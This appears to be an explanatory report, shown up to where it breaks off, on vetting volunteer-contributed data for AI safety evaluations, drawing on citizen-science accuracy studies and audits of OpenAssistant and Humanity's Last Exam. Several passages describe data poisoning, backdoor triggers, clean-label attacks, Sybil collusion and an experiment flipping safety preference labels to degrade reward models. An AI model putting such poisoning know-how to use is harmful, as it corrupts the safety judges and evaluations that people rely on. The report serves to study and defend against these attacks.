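# Vetting volunteer-contributed data for AI safety evaluations against error and deliberate poisoning

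## What volunteers contribute to safety evaluations and how it can go wrong

A safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI system behaves harmfully or could help somebody do harm. Companies, government institutes and academic groups run such tests before and after a model's release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluations" more broadly, for systematic assessments of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. Many safety evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues) reviewed 144 open text datasets on subjects ranging from social bias and toxic language to flattery, power-seeking and attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards.

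About half of the datasets in that review are hand-written, mostly by the researchers who wrote the accompanying papers, and a much smaller share comes from crowdworkers or entrants in public competitions. No research group knows every language, profession and local danger, so some projects accept contributions from anyone, or nearly anyone. A contributor is a person or account that submits items, labels, votes or code to such a project. The people running the project usually cannot tell from the outside whether a contributor is expert, mistaken, bored or hostile. Vetting means finding out, or designing the project so that a contributor's skill and motives matter less.

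### Five kinds of contribution

The most obvious contribution is a test item, which is one unit of a dataset, such as a question, a prompt with its response, or an image. For example, outside academics sent in questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge.

A question usually needs a reference answer, the one scored as correct, and contributors can supply that too. On Weval, an open platform for testing chatbots, they can attach an "ideal" response to a prompt, or a list of things a good response should do. Language models then use either one to grade the chatbots' replies. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* explains that the platform's makers want doctors and teachers to write these criteria from their own practice. Weval already covers mental health safety, among other subjects, according to the same organization's *Notes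 on building collective intelligence into evals*.

A label is a contributor's judgment of an item, such as "unsafe". Volunteers for OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chat assistant, labelled one another's messages. A preference vote is a choice between two responses to the same prompt. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena cast such votes. Evaluation code is the software that gives items to a model and scores its responses. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire invited outsiders to add their own code to a shared collection that the UK AI Security Institute had started with two partners.

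Humanity's Last Exam and Chatbot Arena measure knowledge and popularity more than safety, but they are relevant here because they collect material as openly as volunteer-built safety evaluations do and have the same problems.

Labels are the easiest of the five to reason about, so the example here is an invented project that collects them. It has 10,000 chatbot responses, each with its prompt, and 1,000 volunteers. Five volunteers label each response safe or unsafe, which makes 50 labels per volunteer. The five who label a response are its panel. Aggregation is the rule that combines several labels or votes into one result, and the simplest is a majority vote. The project asked for volunteers because nobody on its staff has read all 10,000 responses.

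### Four sources of bad data

NIST (2025), the American standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Contributors who are not attacking anything can also be classified by what they want, control and know.

Someone who makes an honest error wants to give the right answer but lacks the knowledge to do so, and controls only their own submissions. In the invented project, a volunteer who does not recognise the slang name of a drug may label a dangerous response safe. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014) separates workers who lack ability or training from those who want to be paid without making an effort. The project itself can also cause honest errors. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018), a survey of some 250 papers, lists unclear instructions and awkward interfaces among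 the causes of poor work. These errors are a problem for a panel because an ambiguous instruction can mislead all five members in the same direction.

A careless contributor may know enough to judge the item but is after the payment, the badge or the end of the session. Daniel and colleagues describe the usual shortcuts, which are to answer at random, to generate answers by machine and to copy them from elsewhere. A careless volunteer controls only one account's labels and has no particular result in mind, so random answers will tend to scatter. Habitual answers can still skew the data, because somebody who clicks "safe" 50 times pushes the labels in one direction without meaning to.

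Coordinated manipulation means several accounts acting together to move a result. The contributors might want one company's chatbot to look safer than it is, and they know or can guess that the project takes a majority vote. They usually don't control which items their accounts receive or who else labels those items. The accounts may belong to real people who have agreed on a plan, or they may be Sybil accounts, which are many accounts controlled by one party. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) distinguishes manipulation from carelessness in a simulation that includes both ordinary spammers and colluders who all return one shared label, and it adds such workers until half of all the labels come from them. Agreement does not prove manipulation, though, since Daniel and colleagues cite work on raters whose judgments depend on each other without any hostile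 intent.

A contributor who plants a backdoor is targeting a model that they know, or hope, somebody will train on the data, and may not care about the evaluation's score. They control the items they submit and perhaps the labels. A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In NIST's example, an image classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever a small square of white pixels appears in the picture. Planting a backdoor is a form of poisoning, which means adding or altering data so that a model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. Cruder forms of poisoning aim to make a model worse at everything or wrong about a few chosen cases.

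NIST describes two attacks that matter for volunteer projects. In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker does not control the labels of the poisoned items, so careful volunteers could judge every item correctly and still let the attack through. In a backdoor attack, the attacker must poison the data and later get the trigger into the finished model's input. This makes the attack harder to exploit but also harder to notice, since the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

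In practice, a single wrong label looks the same whichever of the four produced it. Any evidence of intent comes from patterns across many submissions.

### How the use of the data decides the harm

In a test of 100 equally weighted questions, one wrong reference answer lowers an otherwise perfect model's score by one percentage point and raises the score of any model that makes the same mistake. The effect is limited, and the maintainers can correct the answer and rescore every model. Faulty evaluation code is worse, because one bad scoring function can affect every item. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) warn in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* that wide use of a shared repository could spread its errors and biases across the research community.

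Labels and preference votes are often reused as training data for automated judges. One such judge is a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score responses, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. *SAFER* (2025) describes an experiment on two small reward models in which researchers flipped a fraction of the preference labels, so that the worse response in a pair counted as the better one. They chose the pairs using features inside the model that track safety. The reward models became markedly worse at judging safety, most clearly when 5% of the labels were flipped, while their scores on general chat held steady. A less selective method of choosing pairs made them worse at both. An ordinary volunteer could not inspect the model this way, so the experiment is weak evidence of how easy such an attack would be. It does show that an automated judge can become worse at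 judging safety without a routine check of its chat quality revealing the problem.

A poisoned example can plant a behaviour in any model trained on the data, even if the data was meant only for testing. Of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, 112 exist only for evaluation, but developers do train on test data, by accident or deliberately. Bengio and colleagues call this data contamination and define it by the inflated scores it causes.

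*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) has some of the most direct evidence that models have seen test questions in training. It tested four public base models, which have been through only the first, general stage of training. Each was given a few solved examples and one test question, then allowed to keep writing after it answered. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, none of which had been in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. These figures probably understate the exposure, because paraphrases did not count. The exposure is also uneven, since no model reproduced anything from three of the 20 benchmarks.

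These tests measure capability rather than safety, and as far as is known, nobody had poisoned them. But ERNIE reproduced a HumanEval problem, including the original's misspelling "examble". If a model can learn and reproduce a typo from a test file, it can in principle do the same with something a contributor put there on purpose.

According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new benchmarks into repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets. Even access-restricted benchmarks can leak into training data through aggregated data or when one model learns from another's outputs. Safety researchers do some of the copying themselves. Of the 59 safety datasets from 2024 in Röttger and colleagues' review, 34 took some or all of their entries from older datasets. The maintainers of an open test set therefore cannot assume that it will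 be used only for testing.

### Four points at which a project can check

A project can restrict who may contribute. Daniel and colleagues describe selecting people by skills, credentials, reputation and past performance, and using tests to keep out bots. The strictest version is a closed list. Under the policy in Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), only pre-approved contributors may submit code changes. A less strict method is to mix in gold questions, which have known answers, to measure a contributor's reliability. Gold questions are expensive to write, and Daniel and colleagues report that they work worst when one answer is far more common than the others. Safety data can easily have this imbalance. If most of the chatbot's responses are harmless, a volunteer who always clicks "safe" will pass most of the gold questions.

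A project can also control what it accepts, whoever sent it. Reviewers can read each item before it is added, and software can do some of the checking. When a contributor proposes a new listing to Inspect Evals, an AI model checks it, and a security finding blocks the listing until the contributor fixes the problem or a maintainer waives the block. The maintainers write in Inspect Evals' *About the Register* that full quality checks on every submission created "unreasonable amounts of friction", and since May 2026 they have accepted listings that point to outside code instead of the code itself.

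Combining several labels per item with a sensible rule can be more accurate than relying on any one label, and the rule can give more weight to contributors with a good record. This is the natural remedy for honest error and random carelessness, provided the mistakes are reasonably independent. Coordinated manipulation deliberately violates that condition. Combining labels also does little against a poisoned item whose label is correct.

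The remaining chance to catch bad data comes after release, when the project can re-examine what it has published. Experts can check a subset of items, called an expert-verified sample, to estimate the error rate of the whole dataset. This takes far less work than checking everything, though a small sample will probably miss a handful of planted items. Users also find faults, and Inspect Evals asks them to send logs that demonstrate the problem. Faults are much easier to repair with good provenance, the record of who contributed an item, when, and how it was changed. If one account in the invented project proves hostile, the staff can use provenance to find its 50 labels and everything that depended on them. But they cannot recall copies that others have made or models that others have trained.

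### What each kind of evidence can establish

Research on these checks comes from several fields. Citizen science projects, in which volunteers classify galaxies or wildlife photographs, for example, have long compared volunteers' answers with experts' to measure how accurate willing amateurs are on a given task. These comparisons are a poor guide to hostile contributors, because few people have a motive to falsify such classifications. Audits of AI datasets measure errors in the data developers actually use, but an auditor who finds a wrong answer can rarely tell why it is wrong.

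Statisticians who study crowdsourcing can prove how many labels an item needs, or how large a hostile minority a rule for combining labels can tolerate, but the proofs apply only when their assumptions hold. In replayed attacks, researchers test these rules on real records by adding simulated hostile votes or ratings to those a platform has collected and measuring how far the result moves. These tests show how much manipulation it would take to shift the result, but not whether anyone has tried.

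In data poisoning research, experimenters tamper with a known amount of data and train a model on it. They usually then measure the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. Because the experimenters control how much data is tampered with, these studies are the best evidence of cause and effect, at least for the models and training methods they tried. Tests of defences are weaker evidence than they look, since a filter that stops today's attacks may fail against an attacker who has studied it. NIST describes a similar history for inputs altered to fool a trained model, where stronger attacks broke defences that researchers had tested only against weak ones.

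Reported cases of manipulation in open projects show that it happens outside the laboratory, and sometimes show why people do it. The reports cover only attempts that somebody noticed, so a short list of cases could mean either that attacks are rare or that they are well hidden.

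## Citizen science: how closely volunteers' answers match experts'

Ecologists have used volunteers' observations since at least 1900, when the Audubon Society's Christmas Bird Count began, but many professional researchers still distrust the data. One of the most detailed comparisons of volunteers with experts comes from Snapshot Serengeti, a website where members of the public identify animals in photographs from Serengeti National Park in Tanzania. Camera traps take the photographs when they detect heat and movement. *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) reports that more than 28,000 volunteers classified 1.51 million images, and about 27 people looked at each one.

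### How Snapshot Serengeti turned votes into answers

Nobody trained or tested these volunteers. After a short tutorial about the website, they picked from 48 species and groups, with filters such as horn shape and coat pattern to help beginners, or clicked "nothing here". The site kept showing an image to new people until it met one of four conditions:

- The first five people all clicked "nothing here".
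- Ten people in total clicked "nothing here".
- Ten people named the same species, or the same combination of species.
- The image had 25 labels naming a species, whether or not they agreed.

The site could therefore stop showing a clear photo of a giraffe after ten labels, while a blurred photo of an antelope got 25. Volunteers labeled images faster than the cameras took them, so the site showed images again, and those containing animals ended up with between 11 and 57 labels.

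The aggregation rule was a plurality vote, in which the most common answer wins even without a majority. Swanson and colleagues give the example of 15 labels that split into seven for wildebeest, five for buffalo and three for topi, a kind of antelope, so the final answer is wildebeest. Their accuracy figures cover only the 94% of images in which volunteers typically reported a single species.

Experts then examined a random sample of 3,829 images. They could identify the animal in 3,800 of them, and the volunteers' combined answer matched theirs in 3,750, or 97.9% of the whole sample. Individual volunteers were right about 85% of the time. Individual experts scored 96.6% against the experts' consensus, because people tire when looking through thousands of photographs and sometimes click the wrong animal.

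The comparison with single experts may slightly overstate the volunteers' accuracy. Two of the paper's authors made the final identification only when an expert disagreed with the volunteers or marked an image as especially difficult, so a mistake that the expert and the volunteers both made could go unnoticed. The gap is only 1.3 percentage points, so it seems safer to conclude that a large panel of volunteers did about as well as one expert than that it did better.

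Most projects can't get 27 labels per item. To find out how many labels such projects would need, the researchers drew small random sets from each image's existing labels, took a plurality vote of each set, and repeated this 20 times. Accuracy was about 90% with five labels and 95% with ten, and it approached 98% after 20 labels.

An accuracy of 90% is lower than one might expect from five volunteers, which is also the panel size in the invented chatbot project. If each volunteer were right 85% of the time, independently of the others, and there were only two possible answers, the majority would be right 97% of the time. With 48 species to choose from, it should be right even more often, because the wrong votes would be split among different species. The shortfall is probably because volunteers make their mistakes on the same difficult images, where extra votes help less.

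### Deciding which images need an expert

Swanson and colleagues calculated three measures of how far to trust each combined answer. Fraction support is the share of labels that back the winning answer, which is 7 out of 15, or 47%, in the wildebeest example. Fraction blank is the share of people who clicked "nothing here" on an image that ended up classified as containing an animal. Evenness describes how widely the votes spread across the species that people named, leaving out the blanks:

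evenness = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln S

S is the number of different species named, and pᵢ is the share of votes for species i. Evenness is 0 when everyone names the same species and 1 when the votes split equally. In the wildebeest example, the shares are 0.467, 0.333 and 0.2. The numerator is 0.356 + 0.366 + 0.322 = 1.044, and ln 3 is 1.099, so evenness is 0.95, which is close to the maximum even though wildebeest won by two votes.

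Evenness was the best single predictor of a correct answer. Volunteers' answers were correct for 99.8% of images that scored below 0.5, 85% of those above 0.5 and 71% of those above 0.75. Experts can therefore limit their review to images with high scores.

Many of the answers sent for review will still be correct. *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2015), the same team's data paper, gives 14 people's votes on one image. Ten chose spotted hyena, two warthog, one jackal and one wildcat. The evenness of these votes is 0.65, high enough to send the image to an expert, who would have confirmed that it was a spotted hyena.

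The 0.5 threshold doesn't carry over to a project with only two labels. When a panel of five splits four to one between "safe" and "unsafe", evenness is already 0.72, so under the Serengeti rule experts would review every response on which at least one volunteer dissented. If volunteers were right 85% of the time and erred independently, that would be about 5,600 of the invented project's 10,000 responses. Reviewing only the three-to-two splits would reduce the number to about 1,600. A real project would have to choose its threshold using its own expert-verified sample, which Swanson and colleagues recommend every project produce.

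Fraction blank could be used to distinguish images that volunteers got wrong from images that nobody could have identified, apparently because some volunteers who saw a blurred flank or half a leg answered "nothing here" instead of guessing. Evenness was high for both kinds of image, so it could not be used to separate them.

The website had no button for "impossible" or "I don't know", because students who tested a prototype had overused such an option and the researchers decided that it wasted effort. Volunteers therefore could not be right about the 29 images that the experts could not identify, and those images account for just over 36% of the total error. Some chatbot responses are also impossible to judge without knowing who asked and why. A project that offers only "safe" and "unsafe" makes volunteers guess on these responses, without the website's "nothing here" button to signal doubt.

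### Rare species and rare harms

Although the volunteers' combined answers were 97.9% correct on average, accuracy varied widely between species. The answers were right for every giraffe and hippopotamus, but for only 70% of jackals and 50% of aardwolves, which are small relatives of the hyena. These errors barely affect the average because jackals and aardwolves seldom appear. Of the 4,149 image sets that experts checked for the 2015 paper, 1,740 contained wildebeest and 888 contained zebra, but only three contained jackals and two contained aardwolves. Volunteers correctly identified more than 99% of the wildebeest and of the zebra.

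In the 2016 analysis, rare species had more false positives (volunteers reported an animal that was not there) and more false negatives (they failed to report one that was). The relationship with rarity was stronger for false negatives. Appearance also mattered, with most confusion occurring among animals of similar size, shape and colour. Porcupines are uncommon in the data too, but volunteers identified them perfectly because no other animal in the park looks much like them. Swanson and colleagues also suggest that people get less practice with rare species and are especially eager to report them.

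Adding more volunteers solved only part of this problem. Accuracy for jackals and aardwolves improved until about ten people had looked and then levelled off, but for civets, genets and striped hyenas it stayed low even after 30.

Safety data may well follow the same pattern, since the most serious harms are often uncommon and can resemble harmless answers. Suppose that 100 of the invented project's 10,000 responses are dangerous but hard to recognise as such, like a confident but wrong statement about which medicines are safe together. If the panels catch 50 of these and judge everything else correctly, the project can report 99.5% accuracy despite missing half of the dangerous responses. A miss rate for each kind of harm would be much more informative than overall accuracy.

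Estimating the miss rate for rare, dangerous responses requires experts to check many responses. A random expert-verified sample of 500 would contain about five dangerous ones, too few to tell a miss rate of 20% from one of 60%. Swanson and colleagues had the same problem and enlarged their sample to 5,558 images by adding ones that volunteers had labelled as rare species. This helps measure false positives but can't reveal a missed aardwolf, because the volunteers have labelled it as another species.

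They advise experts to look for the misses among the doubtful images of similar-looking animals. The invented project could likewise review responses that a split panel labelled "safe", starting with subjects such as medicine where good and bad answers look alike. This finds a miss only if at least one volunteer noticed something wrong.

### What the volunteers could see

*Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* (Egna, O'Connor and colleagues, 2020) later compared the Serengeti result with those of two other camera-trap projects on the same volunteer platform, both of which also used a plurality vote. The comparison gives some idea of how far the Serengeti result applies to other projects.

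| Project | Agreement with experts | Animal present, but volunteers' answer was "empty" | Wrong species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot Serengeti (Tanzania) | 97.9% | not measured | not measured |
| AmazonCam Tambopata (Peru) | 93.5% | 2% | 4% |
| Wildwatch Kenya | 83.4% | 15% | 2% |

The Kenyan volunteers were good at naming animals and chose the wrong species less often than the volunteers in Peru. They were much worse at noticing that an animal was there, and those misses made up nearly 90% of the project's error.

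Egna and colleagues attribute most of this to the cameras. Those in Kenya took one photograph per trigger, while those in Peru took three and those in the Serengeti usually took three. Volunteers who can flick through three frames will notice a distant gazelle because it moves. The Kenyan volunteers saw single frames in random order, but the experts who checked their answers viewed the photographs in sequence and could spot changes from one to the next. The experts therefore had better information as well as better training, and part of the 83.4% reflects that advantage.

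The projects also differed in habitat, camera settings and panel size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra photographs. The evidence on habitat is better, because the Kenyan project used the same camera method at two sites. For six common kinds of animal, volunteers missed 27% of those present at the open, grassy site and about 10% at the more wooded one. At the grassy site, 42% of the animals they missed were far in the distance.

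One Kenyan image shows how such an error can go undetected by the certainty measures. A giraffe was walking in the far background, but nine volunteers clicked "empty" and one clicked "giraffe", so the plurality answer was "empty". Evenness is calculated without blank votes, so this image would score 0, which indicates perfect agreement. The Serengeti experts checked images from a set that the 2015 paper describes as containing animals, so the 97.9% figure probably leaves out most mistakes of this kind.

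A safety project should check what volunteers can see before blaming their judgment. A volunteer who reads only one chatbot reply may miss a danger that is obvious to an expert who has the whole conversation. This would count as a volunteer's error when checked against the expert-verified sample, but recruiting more volunteers would not fix it.

### Checking reports that others did not witness

Snapshot Serengeti can show the same photograph to 27 people. Many nature projects instead collect sightings, often from a single observer and without a photograph, so they have to check each report another way.

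eBird, a worldwide database of bird sightings, starts with automatic filters. For each region, volunteers with expert local knowledge set the largest number of each species that anyone would expect to see on a given date. In the filter for Lubbock County, Texas, a report of more than ten Chihuahuan ravens triggers a flag, and so does any common raven at all. A barn swallow triggers one only in the months when barn swallows should be elsewhere.

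eBird hides a flagged sighting from the public until a volunteer reviewer for the region has looked at the notes, photographs or recordings. The reviewer either accepts it or leaves it "unconfirmed", visible only to the people who reported it. Reviewers cannot alter the report. When they change a filter, eBird rechecks all the region's old records, so a reviewer can question a sighting years later. Some regions have only one or two reviewers, and flagged reports can wait a long time.

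Such a filter catches only improbable reports. Swanson and colleagues object that it gives no way to check a plausible but wrong entry, such as a rare bird that the observer mistook for a common one. eBird partly compensates by flagging some regular species that are hard to identify and by letting experienced users report misidentified photographs and recordings. Neither measure helps with an ordinary-looking entry that has no photograph or recording attached. In a safety dataset, the comparable error would be a dangerous response labelled "safe", which looks like thousands of correct entries.

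iNaturalist, a platform for sightings of any living thing, asks for a photograph or recording and lets the community identify it. Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*, explain the rule. A record becomes "Research Grade" when it has the required details, such as date and place, and at least two identifications, of which more than two-thirds agree on the species. Anyone may identify, and an expert's opinion counts no more than a beginner's.

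iNaturalist has tested the result repeatedly. For iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* (2024), staff drew 1,000 random records and asked experienced users to check them. To qualify, a user must have been the first to propose a helpful identification of that species or group at least three times. They judged 95% of the Research Grade records correct, 2% incorrect and 3% uncertain. In a round of 10,000 records two months later, iNaturalist (2024) again arrived at 95%. Callaghan and colleagues cite a more recent experiment in which 1% were incorrect and 8% uncertain.

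These checks were less independent than the ones in the Serengeti. The checkers came from the same community that had made the identifications, and in the first round they could see the earlier answers, which several users criticised for encouraging agreement. An outside test, described in Botany One's *The Wisdom of Green-Thumbed Crowds Brings Expertise to Western Australia*, gives some reassurance. For this 2025 study, Mesaglio and colleagues recruited 50 experts to examine plant records from three national parks. The experts found 97% of Research Grade records correct, and 88% of those awaiting confirmation.

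Here too, accuracy is lower for some groups than the average suggests. In the round of 10,000 records, common European fungi scored only 81%. After four rounds and 22,000 records, the samples for every group of rare species were still too small for a confident estimate, according to iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024). In *Accuracy Experiment*, a 2026 iNaturalist forum discussion of a later round, a participant pointed out that species or groups with 100 or fewer records were the least likely to be correctly identified.

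The Australian experts also found errors in 28.9% of records of *Geleznowia*, a genus of shrubs. Until recently botanists recognised only one species in the genus, so any guess at the species was right. They now recognise seven in Western Australia, so many old identifications became wrong even though nobody had made a mistake. Safety labels can go out of date in the same way when a project revises its definition of "unsafe". eBird sets a sensible precedent by running old records through each new filter, which requires keeping the original records.

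### Saving experts for the difficult cases

*The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data* (Baker, Drury and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 259 volunteer projects that had contributed to published research, and could determine how 142 of them verified records. Of those, 118 used experts, 24 relied on community consensus and 14 used automatic checks. All 14 projects with automatic checks also used another method on part of their data.

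For the other 117 projects, Baker and colleagues found no information about verification. Some of these projects may well check their records carefully, but anyone who reuses the data has no way to know. Information was harder to find for projects that were older, had fewer participants or did not require physical evidence such as a photograph. Projects that did not require physical evidence are a particular concern because outsiders can't recheck their records.

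Few projects seem to use what they know about their contributors. Baker and colleagues found 105 projects that considered the species, such as how easily it is confused with another, and 86 that considered the place, date or habitat. Only 13 considered the observer's expertise. The real number may be higher, since a reviewer who knows the local birdwatchers will take their skill into account without writing it down. A contributor's record can be valuable, though. One statistical model that weighted Serengeti volunteers' answers by each volunteer's accuracy did better than an unweighted vote.

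Baker and colleagues propose a tiered system in which automatic checks or community consensus would handle most records, and experts would review only those that remain uncertain or matter most. Experts would probably always review records of species new to the project, rare or invasive species, and animals far outside their usual range. The filters would need regular updating, because a bird in an unexpected place may be evidence that its range is shifting, and a rigid rule would reject that record.

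The review did not test this recommendation against the alternatives. But the Serengeti results support its central idea, since agreement among volunteers identified a large set of images that experts could safely skip. For the invented project, a tiered system might send experts the three-to-two splits and every response on a few high-risk subjects, even when the panel agreed. It should also send them a random sample of the responses that all five volunteers called safe. Otherwise the project would not learn how often a whole panel misses the same problem.

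### Honest mistakes and true answers

People on the platform that hosts Snapshot Serengeti volunteer largely to contribute to science, but some nature projects now also have to watch for AI-altered wildlife photographs. Dishonest contributors could get past the checks on iNaturalist and eBird. Two cooperating accounts can supply the two identifications that iNaturalist requires, and eBird will not flag a false report that stays within the expected numbers.

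All of these comparisons also depend on the experts being right. When the Serengeti experts counted animals instead of naming them, they agreed with each other on only 74% of the 135 photographs that more than one of them examined. The volunteers' median count matched the experts' 75% of the time. By that standard the volunteers were as good as the experts, but neither group's counts were reliable enough to use as reference answers.

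The animal counts had a definite correct answer, but some safety labels may not. Whether a chatbot's diet advice to a teenager is safe can depend on the teenager's health and on how much risk the labeller thinks acceptable. Two qualified doctors might read the whole conversation and still disagree. A three-to-two split on such a response may accurately reflect informed opinion, and sending it to an expert would replace five opinions with one. Swanson and colleagues recommend reporting the range of volunteers' animal counts instead of a single number, and a safety project could likewise publish the split alongside the label.

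## Audits of AI datasets and test suites built from open contributions

OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote and rated conversations for training a chat assistant. The project collected fewer than three quality ratings per message, compared with about 27 labels per photograph at Snapshot Serengeti. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project checked its material before releasing 161,443 messages in 35 languages, along with 461,292 ratings. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed all but 8,576 of the messages. The project is still a useful example because it relied on volunteers at every stage, including moderation.

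### How OpenAssistant checked a message

A volunteer's opening prompt, such as a question about how long home-made garlic oil keeps, first went into a lottery, because many people wanted to write these prompts and the project could continue only a fixed number of conversations at once. If the lottery picked the prompt, several other volunteers labelled it before anyone answered. The software discarded prompts labelled as spam or unsuitable, since dozens of later tasks could depend on a single prompt.

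Other volunteers then wrote replies as the assistant. One might have wrongly answered that the oil keeps for weeks at room temperature, where it can become poisonous. The volunteers who labelled this reply had to decide whether it was spam and whether it broke the guidelines, for example by including hate speech or somebody's personal details. They also rated it on five-point scales for qualities such as creativity, politeness and harmlessness. The software automatically removed messages that several people flagged as spam, and sent messages labelled with other violations to a human moderator.

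Other volunteers ranked the reply against other answers to the same question. The project merged their rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that compares options in pairs and gives priority to the clearest majorities. A conversation counted as complete once it had all its messages and moderation had finished. Moderators could delete a single message or everything from one user. The project kept deleted messages in its records but excluded them from the training data, and any replies to them had to be removed too.

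These steps would have worked well against an insult or an advertisement. The garlic answer could have passed all of them because it is polite, relevant and grammatical, and no step required anyone to look up whether it was true.

Contributors earned points, and much of the credit for a reply depended on how others later judged it. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received. Kilcher and colleagues found it effective for letting a few moderators monitor thousands of users. But it works only if other volunteers notice a problem, so whoever wrote the garlic answer would not have appeared near the top.

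### What the OpenAssistant team found in its own data

A few "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the dataset. This affects honest error as well as manipulation, since one very active person who misreads a guideline can repeat the mistake thousands of times. Kilcher and colleagues also think some users may have entered text automatically, despite the project's efforts to prevent copying.

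Less is known about who the volunteers were. A survey announced on the project's chat server drew 270 answers, about 2% of the number of volunteers. The team reports that 89.1% of contributors identified as male and that their median age was 26. Volunteers who were still active were more likely to see and answer the survey, so these figures may not describe those who wrote a few messages and left.

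To test the moderation, the team ran Detoxify, an automatic detector of toxic language, on 74,781 messages. Deleted messages scored higher than retained ones in all six categories. The average score for sexually explicit content was 1.39% among deleted messages and 0.18% among retained ones.

Moderation therefore removed the right kind of message, but the comparison is weak evidence of how much it missed. If the scores are treated as probabilities, about 48 of the 3,422 deleted messages in the sample and 126 of the 71,359 retained ones would be explicit. Much of the 126 may come from tiny scores on harmless messages, and people would have to read a random sample of the retained messages to find out. They would also find errors like the garlic answer, which contains no toxic language for Detoxify to detect.

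Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe content may remain, and they recommend using their models only for academic research. They released the data in several versions, including one made up of the messages the project had filtered out as spam. This lets other researchers inspect the removed messages and apply stricter filters.

### Prizes for questions that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions, also depended on outside contributors, but not all of them were unpaid. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone who contributed an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

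A question reached human reviewers only if several leading AI models failed to answer it correctly. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. Experts then reviewed these in two rounds, the first to rate and improve them and the second to choose the best. Reviewers did not have to verify the full accuracy of a contributor's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. The limit is understandable, since an hour on each question would have taken one person more than six years of full-time work. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report faulty questions through a bug bounty.

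Accepting only questions that models fail makes a test harder, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong reference answer. If the models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those survive. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions survive too, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%, without anyone cheating. If the models answered 90% of the sound questions correctly, the share would be about 34%.

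Human review after the filter can bring the share of wrong answers back down, but five minutes is seldom long enough for a reviewer to recognise a wrong answer to a question that leading models and most specialists can't answer. The prizes also give contributors a reason to make a question more obscure or misleading if models keep answering it correctly.

### Why three error rates disagree

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for research, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that 29 ± 3.7% had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed literature. The audit combined human review with AI-backed analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

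One of the disputed questions asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the reference answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson, that it would probably be a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. Another question asked how soon a pharmacist must use a single-dose glass ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The reference answer was one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert read the official standard to mean that this limit applies to vials and that ampoules must be used immediately.

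FutureHouse found that the ampoule error probably came from a misleading slide in an online presentation, and that AI research tools often repeat the error, so an AI check could have confirmed the wrong answer. Extra opinions don't help when they all rely on the same bad source, or when the same ambiguous instruction misleads a whole panel.

Phan and colleagues, who made the test, then ran their own reviews. They estimate that experts disagreed with the reference answer for 15.4% of the public questions and about 18% of a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. The figure for that subset would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question.

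Most of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore seems to come from the rule for counting an error. Counting an error whenever a single reviewer disagrees with an answer catches more real faults, but it also includes that reviewer's mistakes. The subsets were not identical either, and FutureHouse looked for published evidence against an answer, while the makers asked whether experts agreed with it. A literature search can also fail to find support for a true answer. For instance, FutureHouse rejected the claim that adult snakeflies have been recorded feeding on nectar, partly because it could find such records only for related insects.

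Phan and colleagues point out that experts often disagree on difficult material, including physicians on complex health topics, which is a fair reason not to count all of the 18% as errors. But under the project's instructions to reviewers, questions should have an "objectively correct, univocal answer", and a question on which qualified people disagree doesn't meet that standard even if the reference answer is right.

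FutureHouse responded to its findings by releasing a smaller set of questions that had passed both human and AI checks. This gives chemists and biologists a cleaner test, but the questions in other subjects are unchanged.

### Rechecking all 2,500 questions

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the entire test in *HLE-Verified*. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those the test ranks. They divided each item into three parts: the problem, the final answer and the rationale (the contributor's explanation of the answer).

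In the first stage, outside experts judged each part of an item. Several AI models also tried to solve the problem eight times each, and the auditors compared the results with the reference answer. Internal experts then weighed both kinds of evidence and accepted an item unchanged only if the problem and answer both appeared sound. 668 items passed.

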